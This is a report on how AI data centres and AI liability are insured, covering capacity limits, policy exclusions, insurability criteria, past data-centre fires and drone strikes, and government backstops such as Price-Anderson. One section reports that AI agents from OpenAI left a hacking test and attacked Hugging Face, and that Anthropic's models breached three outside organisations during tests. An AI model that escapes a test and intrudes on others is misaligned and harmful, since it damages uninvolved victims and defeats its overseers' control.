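Willis argues that buyers ask for too much insurance. Alastair Swift, who heads its digital infrastructure group, says in Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* (2026) that "the capacity is there." Willis thinks many operators would do better to spend money on flood protection or stronger buildings and choose a coverage limit that fits a realistic loss. But S&P Global Ratings expects the protection gap to persist. Insurance Business' *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (2026) still reported in November that values had outgrown the cover available.

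Much of this disagreement comes from whether the market's capacity is compared with the probable maximum loss or with the site's total value. For the hypothetical $25 billion campus, a market of $15 billion could cover the probable maximum loss of $6 billion more than twice over, but would leave $10 billion of the total value uninsured. An owner worried about a fire in one building can probably buy enough cover, while a lender that wants the whole site insured probably can't get it. Price may also explain part of the difference, because Willis's figure is what the market could offer and the $8.5 billion is what the largest buyers typically get.

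Willis earns money from arranging insurance, so its advice to buy less deserves some weight, although it also sells the risk analysis it recommends. Its case is weaker where it assumes that engineers can estimate a realistic loss. Few of the largest new campuses are fully operational, and none had suffered a major loss when ENR surveyed the market. If a tornado can hit more buildings than modelers assume, limits that look generous now are too low. The $15 billion also doesn't address outages without physical damage, for which insurers offer few policies of any size.

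Insurers had plenty of capital in 2026. KBRA, a rating agency, found that catastrophe reinsurance cost 10% to 25% less at the June renewals. *Capex 'super-cycle' among largest commercial P&C opportunities in decades* (Wells, 2026) summarises a September report from the Swiss Re Institute, which concluded that the main constraint on cover is insurers' confidence in using their capital on such complex risks. More experience with these risks could therefore increase the cover available, provided that claims are low.

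A large loss could make cover harder to renew. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion or $2.5 billion but would then review their prices and terms more closely. Property policies usually last a year, while loans and chip leases can run for five years or more. After a disaster at another company's campus, an operator that promised its lenders $8 billion of cover might be able to renew only half of it.

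## Insurance available for harm that AI does to others

Liability insurance pays the damages a policyholder owes to other people. A developer would need it if its model disabled a hospital's computers, because property insurance on a cluster does not cover that harm. Insurers sell far less liability insurance for AI than property insurance for buildings and chips. The largest reported liability cover for a developer is about $300 million, and specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

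### Cover for developers

The Financial Times reported on 8 October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon, according to people familiar with the policy. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the figure. The Financial Times report is now more than a year old, so OpenAI's cover may have changed.

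Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times that amount, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. The $100 billion accident in the earlier example would be more than 300 times that amount. Kevin Kalinich, who works on such risks at Aon, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, but a captive would pay claims mostly with the developer's own money.

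Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company paid $200,000 in that period and a faulty answer cost it $5 million, it could recover at most $200,000. The main exception is for intellectual property claims against customers, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to cover.

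The cap doesn't protect OpenAI against Hugging Face, because a contract can't bind a company that isn't party to it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, so it also has no contractual promise to enforce. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

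A business that uses someone else's model has more kinds of insurance that might apply. It probably has general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, and it may also have professional or cyber policies. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so they neither expressly cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most insurance for AI agents is silent, meaning that it comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Agents carry out tasks, such as making payments or changing files, with little supervision. Insurers have collected no premium for the added risk and often don't know they have it. Trout's employer sells explicit AI cover, so it would gain if businesses stopped relying on silent policies.

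The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance customers in six countries. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI, but some may be wrong. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. That case wasn't about AI, but it shows that a company can discover after being sued that its policies don't apply.

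Specialist insurers explicitly cover harm caused by AI. Armilla AI sells policies with a $25 million limit, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, that cover errors, false statements and regulatory violations by AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a $50 million limit, requires customers to meet its safety standard and has outside testers check them every quarter. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI system performs worse than agreed. For example, a policy might pay if a fraud detector misses more than 2% of cases. Such a policy mainly protects whoever depends on the detector, and a stranger harmed by it would still have to sue.

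These limits are high enough to cover some well-known AI losses. Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate its executives. The limits are too low to cover the $110 million that a plaintiff has claimed from Google over false statements in its AI search summaries.

A business that only uses an outside model can have trouble buying even this limited coverage. AXA XL's cyber policy add-on covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The insurer can inspect how a customer trains and tests its own model, but a business using an outside model has little to show the insurer.

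### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from standard policies. The Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk that writes policy wording used by many American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. By CSIS's count, more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions that year. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, described "a major shift" in how the industry treats AI risks.

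Insurers usually need a state's approval to change these policies. The Information first reported on 23 April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The 80% figure counts requests rather than businesses that have lost cover, and an insurer with approval may choose not to use the exclusion. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims from generative AI were likely to increase, but AIG has also said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

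W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion, first reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to trigger it. For example, if a customer injured by a badly assembled chair alleged that AI wrote the instructions, the insurer could refuse to defend the furniture company even if an employee had written every word.

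CSIS also uses a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy to illustrate insurers' retreat from AI risks. It counts the risk as excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations, which overstates the problem. The Geneva Association adapted the table from a 2023 analysis by Aon, so it predates the new exclusions. Many of the combinations would lack cover for any technology, since a policy against employees' discrimination claims, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall. According to the original key, customers can also add tailored cover for the excluded risks.

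### One faulty model and thousands of claims

The largest obstacle to higher limits is that many policyholders use the same few models. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If one of their models starts giving dangerous medical advice or leaking customer data, it may do so at every company that uses it. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

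Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of an AI claim costing $5 million. It expects to pay $50 million a year and charges $70 million in premiums. Then a fault appears in a model that 400 of its customers use, and each of them faces a $5 million claim. The insurer owes $2 billion, or nearly 29 years of premiums. An insurer can reduce its risk from tornadoes by selling policies in different regions, but selling to hospitals in Ohio and banks in Singapore might not reduce this risk, because they might all use the same model.

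Reinsurance may not solve the problem either, because the reinsurer often also covers other insurers with the same exposure. The contract may also leave unclear what counts as one event. A reinsurer that pays for losses above $100 million per event would owe up to $1.9 billion if all 400 claims counted as one event, but nothing if each counted separately, because no single claim comes near $100 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers define in advance what connects such claims.

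They also suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, at least while nobody can estimate the size of those losses. This would protect the insurer in the example but leave its 400 customers uninsured for a fault they could neither see nor fix.

A fault in a shared model wouldn't necessarily hurt every company that uses it. One company might have a person check each answer, and another might use an older version of the model. Ordinary software can also fail in many places at once, as it did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. CSIS mentions that outage but argues elsewhere that the structure of individual companies' systems limits losses in cyber insurance. The outage suggests that cyber insurers already face a similar problem, so their experience may be more useful for AI than CSIS allows.

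### The nine criteria of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Concern about generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One failure could disrupt whole sectors |
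| Average loss | Typical claims of moderate size | Fines and damaged reputations can make incidents costly |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know far more about the risk than it does | Insurers struggle to check how businesses use and maintain their systems |
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without proper testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There is little past data, and uses vary widely |
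| Adequate premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty makes cover expensive for small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Policies might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear and stable law | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

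AI fails the first three. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) identifies the same three as the main difficulties in its summary of the assessment.

CSIS reports this result inconsistently. Its executive summary and main text say that generative AI fails three criteria and strains five more, and the main text names the three failures as maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. But its list of key judgements says that AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it names loss frequency instead of average loss. The main text is probably correct, because it matches the Geneva Association's own summary.

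The mix-up matters because the two problems may improve at different speeds. The Geneva Association expects enough AI losses within a few years for insurers to estimate how often they happen. Estimating how much a typical loss costs could take longer. CSIS illustrates this with losses ranging from Air Canada's $812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, but wrongly attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. Arup's loss came from a deliberate fraud, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. An insurer that priced these kinds of claim separately would face a narrower range of losses for each.

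The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective. Insurers can still cover a risk that fails a criterion by capping what they pay, as the specialist insurers do with their limits of $25 million and $50 million. Losses above the cap fall on the developer or its victims. The assessment covers ordinary business uses, such as chatbots and automated documents, and a model that could shut down a power grid would do even worse on the first criterion.

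### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurers can pay for research into safer methods, charge careless customers more, or refuse to cover them. The dispute is whether insurers would do enough of this to outweigh the moral hazard insurance creates.

Trout argued in December 2025 that insurers can do the most good where a company faces little other pressure to prevent harm. A developer whose chatbot insults its users will lose customers, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. Developers also have a weaker incentive to invest in safety because they are racing for market share and their rivals get some of the benefit of their safety research.

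Competing insurers face a similar problem. Suppose a $30 million study would show developers how to avoid accidents that cost five insurers $10 million each. Together the insurers would save $50 million, but none would pay for the study alone. A single insurer covering all the developers would save the full $50 million, so it would have a reason to fund the study.

Trout therefore wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, in a way that encourages one specialised insurer to form, preferably a mutual (owned by its policyholders). Developers couldn't meet the requirement solely through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because no outsider would have money at risk. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine accidents would work worse, and he doesn't expect the specialised insurer to form without government action.

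Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much more sceptical. Cyber insurance became a large business without making its customers much safer. Their 2025 study of the industry, as CSIS summarises it, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. An insurer that insisted on a costly inspection could lose the customer to a rival with a short questionnaire. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms. Paying a $1 million ransom can be cheaper for an insurer than covering a $5 million shutdown, but the money helps criminals attack others.

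Cyber insurance has existed for decades, so its record is stronger evidence than Trout has for his specialised insurer, which doesn't exist. But cyber insurers had to watch thousands of companies, while an insurer for a handful of developers could study each one closely and require access to its models as a condition of cover. It would need that access, because outsiders can struggle to evaluate a model without it. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, and a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re found that outsiders could not properly evaluate it and that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

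Underwriters don't know much even about ordinary users of AI. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that most of their answers rested on opinion because they collected little data on how customers used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to gather the data. CSIS accepts their account of cyber insurance and proposes that independent bodies verify AI systems for insurers. Fathom, the non-profit that paid for CSIS's report, developed that idea.

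In May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears that AI is hard to insure "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. The new specialist policies support their view, since insurers created these without government help. But policies capped at $50 million are evidence about routine losses and provide little evidence of whether anyone would insure a $100 billion accident. AI cover could also grow as Abraham and Sharkey expect without improving safety, which Schwarcz and Wolff think happened with cyber insurance.

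### American liability proposals in late 2026

Companies' demand for AI insurance depends largely on how easily victims can win damages. Congress hadn't settled the liability rules by late 2026, and in October Mondaq reported that competing federal proposals were unlikely to pass soon. Some people in government and the industry opposed shielding developers from liability because they believed the threat of lawsuits made companies manage their risks.

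Two bills would make it easier to sue after a hacking incident. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto their bills, so the outcome is uncertain.

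*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in the same month, Trump's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, so that developers would be more willing to report serious incidents. In October, the task force had warned developers that they had to report incidents or face consequences. The new advice applies to agency penalties and doesn't remove a victim's right to sue for damages, so it shouldn't do much to reduce the need for liability insurance. Access to the reports might help insurers, because they have so few past losses to learn from.

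Some states would offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for inspections. Connecticut will license up to five independent verifiers from July 2027, and a developer whose system passes can use the result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio goes further by having courts presume that a verified developer isn't liable for harm in the category that the verifier checked. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had intentionally done wrong, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk, so someone harmed by ordinary carelessness would probably get nothing.

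The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. That removes one conflict of interest, but a verifier that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

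### How the liability rule changes the demand for cover

Suppose a company with $50 million of assets uses a model that has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of harm to others. Paying $20 million would cost the company another $12 million in lost contracts and expensive borrowing. An insurer charges 40% more than it expects to pay in claims.

| Liability rule | Expected damages per year | Most the company would pay | Premium | Buys cover? |
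| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims win one case in four | $50,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 | yes |
| Victims always win | $200,000 | $320,000 | $280,000 | yes |
| Victims always win, but the law caps damages at $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | no |

The stricter rule quadruples what the company spends on insurance, although it would have bought a policy anyway. Under the cap, the company has no reason to buy insurance because it can pay $1 million out of cash, and the victims bear the other $19 million.

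A stricter rule has less effect on a judgment-proof company, which has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

For the largest developers, the shortage of cover matters more than demand. A stricter rule would make OpenAI want more than $300 million of cover, but insurers might offer less if they couldn't predict how courts would apply the rule. The hacking bills could similarly widen the gap between demand and supply for businesses that use agents. They would give those businesses a new reason to insure, while Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for agents in its standard policies.

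## Who paid in actual failures, and who was asked to guarantee AI projects

Only a few data-centre failures have a public record of who paid, and none destroyed a large AI cluster. The fullest record is for a 2021 fire in France, where insurers covered more than half of the estimated cost. Data-centre owners have published much less about the failures of 2025 and 2026.

### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

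OVHcloud, a French company that rents out servers, had several data-centre buildings side by side in Strasbourg. Early on 10 March 2021, a fire started in rooms holding batteries and backup power equipment. It destroyed one building and damaged four of the twelve rooms in another. BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigation office, recorded no injuries but found that the site had no automatic extinguishing system (*Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données*, 2022).

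The backup power made the fire harder to fight. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* explains that firefighters saw electrical arcing and held back most of their water until they could cut the power. Power was cut to the burning building 38 minutes after the first alarm and to the rest of the campus 15 minutes later, so customers in undamaged buildings lost service too. About 65,000 customers had outages, and some lost data permanently. A probable maximum loss based on one building would have been roughly right for the property damage in Strasbourg but far too low for the interruption.

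OVHcloud had to publish the cost of the fire because it was about to list its shares. DCD's *Fire could cost OVHcloud €105 million, IPO filing reveals* (2021) puts the total at €105 million ($122 million). Scrapping and replacing servers cost €34.2 million, about a third of the total. Credits and vouchers for customers came to €33.5 million, and the company set aside €32.3 million for experts, legal procedures and damages it might never have to pay.

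By then OVHcloud had spent €61 million, and insurers had covered €58 million of it. That was 95% of the money spent and 55% of the estimated total. DCD mentions no public compensation for the company or its customers.

Some customers who lost data did much worse. Backup was an optional extra for most of them, and many hadn't bought it. France Bati Courtage had bought it, but OVHcloud kept the copies in the same building as the originals, and the fire destroyed both. According to DCD's *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data*, French courts at first awarded two customers about €250,000 between them. France Bati Courtage had claimed millions. In April 2025, BTW Media reports, an appeal court upheld the liability limits in the company's contract and cut its award to €1,800.48. More than 130 customers also joined a group claim, which OVHcloud could settle privately.

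The fire affected OVHcloud's insurance for years. OVHcloud's *2022 Annual Results* (2022) include €4 million of one-off costs, mostly surcharges on insurance premiums. OVHcloud (2025) says its French property policy was extremely difficult to renew after the fire because insurers attached many conditions. The insurers dropped those conditions as OVHcloud carried out a fire-prevention programme, and the company expected its premium for 2026 to be about 59% lower than for 2025. This is some evidence that property insurers can push an operator to improve safety, although OVHcloud also had its own reasons to avoid another fire.

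OVHcloud's new property policy was due to cover €500 million per loss, which the company considers its maximum possible loss. An AI developer with a $25 billion campus can't buy cover for its maximum possible loss. OVHcloud's professional liability and cyber insurance covers only €20 million per insurance period. If 65,000 customers shared that equally, each would receive about €308.

### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

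The National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for the South Korean government. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at its centre in Daejeon while workers were cutting the power so that batteries could be replaced. The Asia Business Daily reports that a contractor's employee suffered burns. Firefighters first used gas because large amounts of water could have destroyed data, but the flames came back, and many of the 192 lithium battery packs burned.

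The centre held 647 government systems. The fire directly damaged 96 of them and forced hundreds of services offline, according to *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (Lee, 2025). Three days after the fire, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that the government expected to need up to a month to restore the damaged systems. Six days after the shutdown, the recovery rate was still between 10% and 20%.

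No public total for the loss or report of an insurance payout has appeared. Without insurance, taxpayers would bear the full cost of the repairs, including the work of more than 700 people sent to help. The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Chaos, but Public Anxiety Grows Amid Slow Recovery* describes early discussions about compensating people case by case, so those who lost money because a government website was down seem to have had no fixed entitlement to compensation.

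A state that spreads its losses over millions of taxpayers may have good reason to go without insurance, but it still has to pay for precautions. The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints* reports that officials first discussed a backup centre in Gongju in 2008 and still hadn't opened it when the Daejeon centre burned, partly because they lacked the money. OVHcloud's insurers could make renewal difficult until the company improved its fire protection. A government that insures itself has no outside insurer to apply that pressure, so its own auditors or legislature would have to.

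Two earlier fires at private Korean data centres show how little the public can learn about insurance. After a 2014 fire at a Samsung SDS centre in Gwacheon, insurers paid about 31.8 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Faces Daily Loss of 20 Billion Won* reports that this was not considered large, given the damage and the compensation that banks and other financial companies paid their customers. In 2022 a fire at SK C&C's centre in Pangyo disrupted the services of Kakao, an internet company. SK C&C didn't disclose how much insurance it would receive or whether it was covered for harm to third parties. If it had too little cover, it would probably have to pay for much of the damage itself.

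### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and struck near the third, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks.

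Cloud companies divide each region into zones so customers can keep running if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) explains that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. A customer that had paid to spread its systems across those two zones could still have lost service. Insurers face the same problem when they treat several buildings or sites as independent risks.

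The only published figure for Amazon's loss is about $150 million in credits to customers. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* attributes it to Forbes. The figure excludes the cost of repairing buildings and replacing servers.

Moneywise also states that insurance didn't cover the damage, but its evidence is weak. Tom Harper, a data-centre specialist at the broker Gallagher, said that "typically, a policy excludes war", which describes the market in general. Amazon probably bore most of the loss itself, but this can't be confirmed because the terms of its policies aren't public, and it could have bought separate war cover.

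Amazon could easily afford the $150 million in credits, which equaled about 14 hours of operating income at the rate it reported for the first three months of the year, when it earned $23.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). A company with only one campus would be far more exposed. If a drone destroyed one building of the hypothetical $25 billion campus and the policy excluded war, the owner would pay the whole $2.5 billion, instead of the $100 million it paid in the battery fire example.

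No government has reported paying Amazon or its customers. Amazon might have a better claim to public help than the victim of an ordinary fire, because the attackers said they chose the sites for their links to the US government. But it is unclear whether the United States or the Gulf state hosting each site should pay. Service credits are worth little to customers whose data the strikes erased.

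### AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

The intrusions disclosed in July and August 2026 did not damage the developers' own clusters. OpenAI's agents left a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. None of the victims had agreed to take part in the tests.

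Neither developer has published an estimate of what the victims lost. The victims' costs probably include outside investigators, staff time, rebuilding systems and warning customers. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power for community defences, so that figure doesn't measure its own loss.

No insurance payment is public either. If an intrusion costs a victim $5 million and its cyber policy has a $500,000 retention, the insurer pays $4.5 million and can then usually sue the developer to recover it. If the developer has liability insurance that covers the claim, the developer's insurer may end up paying. A victim with no cyber policy, or one that excludes AI, has to pay the full $5 million first and then decide whether suing is worth the expense. The victims of the 2026 intrusions and their insurers probably bore most of the cost, at least at first.

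The state hasn't reported compensating any of the four affected companies and organisations. That isn't surprising, since their damage was limited and they have a much weaker case for relief than a city without water. OpenAI could also pay for a loss of this size itself. Its reported $300 million of liability cover was three times what Hugging Face asked for, though nobody has said whether the policy would cover an attack by OpenAI's own models.

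A victim also has to find out who attacked it before it can claim compensation. An organisation that discovers an intrusion may pay investigators for months before a developer admits that its model was responsible, and if the developer never finds out, nobody will be billed.

### OpenAI's remark about a federal backstop

The financing disputes concern a different risk, that an AI company cannot repay those who financed its data centres. After OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised and then retracted the idea of federal loan guarantees, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

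The government didn't provide the guarantee, and nobody published an amount for it. OpenAI hasn't defaulted, so the dispute has involved no insurance payout or victims.

Sacks's reason is more informative than his promise, because q, the chance of relief in the earlier formula, is lower if other companies can take over the failed company's work. His argument is convincing for a developer that fails because customers prefer its rivals. It is much less convincing if a slump in demand ruins several developers at once, or if one storm stops several clusters. It also doesn't address people harmed by a model, who would still have hospital bills even if a competitor survived.

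Friar's remark shows that a senior executive thought federal support for borrowing was worth discussing in public, but not that OpenAI expected the government to replace a burned cluster or compensate third parties for damage. The quick retraction isn't strong evidence that OpenAI expected no help, since criticism alone could explain it. To settle the question, the company would have to disclose how much insurance it buys and whether hopes of government relief affect that decision.

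### Nvidia's proposed guarantee for the Ohio campus

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of OpenAI's obligations, the kind of guarantee that Sacks had earlier ruled out for the government. It would let OpenAI lease a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which many lenders require before they lend cheaply. With the guarantee, they could rely on Nvidia's ability to pay instead (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*).

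The $250 billion covered the lease and construction debt but not the chips, which the companies were discussing separately. The whole project could cost more than $500 billion, according to the Journal's report in Mint.

By 21 August, the Journal was reporting a smaller commitment of less than $120 billion. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) says this guarantee covers only the first phase, about 5 gigawatts, with the rest left for later talks. Most of the cut came from covering half as much of the campus, since the guarantee worked out at $25 billion per gigawatt in the original plan and up to $24 billion in the new one. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the size of the original risk had made Nvidia's investors nervous.

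Such a guarantee covers default, whatever causes it. The terms aren't public, but if Nvidia promised to pay the rent and construction debt whenever OpenAI failed to, the results would look roughly like this:

| Event | What Nvidia pays under the guarantee | Who else bears a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for AI falls and OpenAI defaults | the unpaid rent and debt | OpenAI's shareholders and unsecured lenders |
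| A tornado destroys half the campus, but OpenAI keeps paying | nothing | the owners of the buildings and chips, and their insurers |
| A tornado destroys half the campus and OpenAI defaults | whatever rent and debt insurance leaves unpaid | the owners, their insurers and OpenAI's shareholders |
| A model harms strangers and OpenAI pays the damages | nothing | OpenAI and its liability insurers |
| A model does so much harm that the damages bankrupt OpenAI | the unpaid rent and debt | victims whose damages OpenAI can't pay |

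In the last case, Nvidia would pay the landlord and lenders while the victims waited for a share of OpenAI's remaining assets. A guarantor that pays a debt usually takes over the creditor's claim, so Nvidia might compete with the victims for those assets.

Nvidia is also a risky guarantor against a slump. If companies stopped buying AI services, OpenAI might default just as Nvidia's chip sales collapsed, and Nvidia would owe up to $120 billion when it could least afford it. A fire in Ohio would be easier for Nvidia to survive, because its other customers would keep buying chips and the owner might order replacements. An insurer would prefer to cover the fire for the same reason.

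The talks are weak evidence of whether lenders expect a public rescue. Suppose lenders think OpenAI has a 3% chance of defaulting each year, and that in a default they would lose half of what it owed them. On $100 billion of debt, their expected loss is $1.5 billion a year. If they expected the state to cover half of that on average, they would still expect to lose $750 million a year, and would still want Nvidia's guarantee. Their interest in a guarantee suggests only that they don't regard a rescue as practically certain.

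The government was somewhat involved in the project even though it didn't guarantee the debt. It controls the campus's power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and Mint reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide who would get the power. That could make a future rescue somewhat more likely, because officials who helped arrange the project might not want it to fail. But the government could also give the power to another company and let OpenAI's investors take the loss.

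### Limits of the record

These cases can't provide a starting estimate of q, the chance of relief. No government is known to have compensated OVHcloud, Amazon or the victims of the AI agents, but the companies could apparently survive their losses, so no government had to choose between a rescue and a collapse. In Daejeon the state owned the centre, and its spending on repairs wasn't relief to anyone else.

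None of the losses with a published figure came close to the $8.5 billion at which the largest insurance packages typically stop, but this does not show that losses that large are very rare. Even if 100 large sites ran for two years without one being destroyed, a site's annual chance of destruction could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The indebted developer's decision to insure depended on whether that chance was above about 0.09%.

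The public also sees an uneven selection of cases. OVHcloud published its costs because it wanted to sell shares that year, and Amazon can absorb $150 million without explaining who paid for the rest. Companies often settle claims in private, so if OpenAI had paid Hugging Face in return for its silence, the public record would look much the same as if it had paid nothing.

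## How existing government backstops have worked

No government had promised to help OVHcloud, Amazon or the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026. The United States has promised such help for nuclear power (1957), commercial space launches (1988) and terrorism insurance (2002). Each scheme covers catastrophes, and private insurance pays first. A nuclear plant or launch company can't get a licence without showing that it can pay claims, usually by buying insurance, and a property owner who declines terrorism cover receives nothing from the terrorism scheme. These rules avoid the simplest kind of charity hazard, in which people go uninsured because they expect government help.

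### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public from a nuclear power plant accident, but not the owner's loss of the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that Congress capped each operator's liability to encourage private investment. Figures from the NRC give these layers for an accident at a large plant:

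| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance for the site | the first $500 million | insurers, in return for a yearly premium |
| Charges after the accident | about $15 billion | the owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | about $750 million | the same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor |
| Further relief | no fixed amount | taxpayers, if Congress decides to help |

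After a nuclear accident with $2 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would share the other $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that every reactor of at least 100 megawatts owes an equal share, no matter how carefully its owner runs it. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules also limit the charge to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full $158 million that an owner can owe for each reactor would take more than six years.

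Taxpayers originally had a larger role. In 1957 insurers would sell only $60 million of coverage, so the government promised another $500 million and charged plants a flat $30 a year per megawatt of heat output, regardless of how safe they were. A 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. That would have covered the government's expected cost only if the chance of an accident that used up the whole $500 million was below about 1 in 5,600 per year, and nobody had enough experience with reactors to know whether it was. Congress began replacing the government's layer with the charges on operators in 1975, and the change was complete by 1982.

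### One party pays, up to a limit

If a faulty pump causes a nuclear accident, victims can still sue the pump's manufacturer, but the plant owner's insurance and the industry pool pay the damages. In many other countries, only the operator is liable. Trout favours this exclusive liability because it reduces litigation and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy. Insurers willing to risk $500 million on an accident might offer only $50 million each to ten companies that needed separate policies. But exclusive liability also leaves the pump's manufacturer with less to lose from a bad pump, unless the plant's owner holds it to a strict contract.

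The owner owes nothing beyond the layers in the table. Trout argues that a cap need not make companies careless, because a company can't pay more than it owns anyway. This argument holds if the cap is well above the company's assets. An owner with $50 billion of assets would have much more to lose without the $16 billion cap, so the cap weakens its incentive to take care.

### Three Mile Island

The act's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers set up a local office within days and paid living expenses to families who had left the area. They later settled claims for economic losses, bringing the total to about $71 million, including legal costs. The private insurance layer covered the full amount, so the other reactor owners paid nothing.

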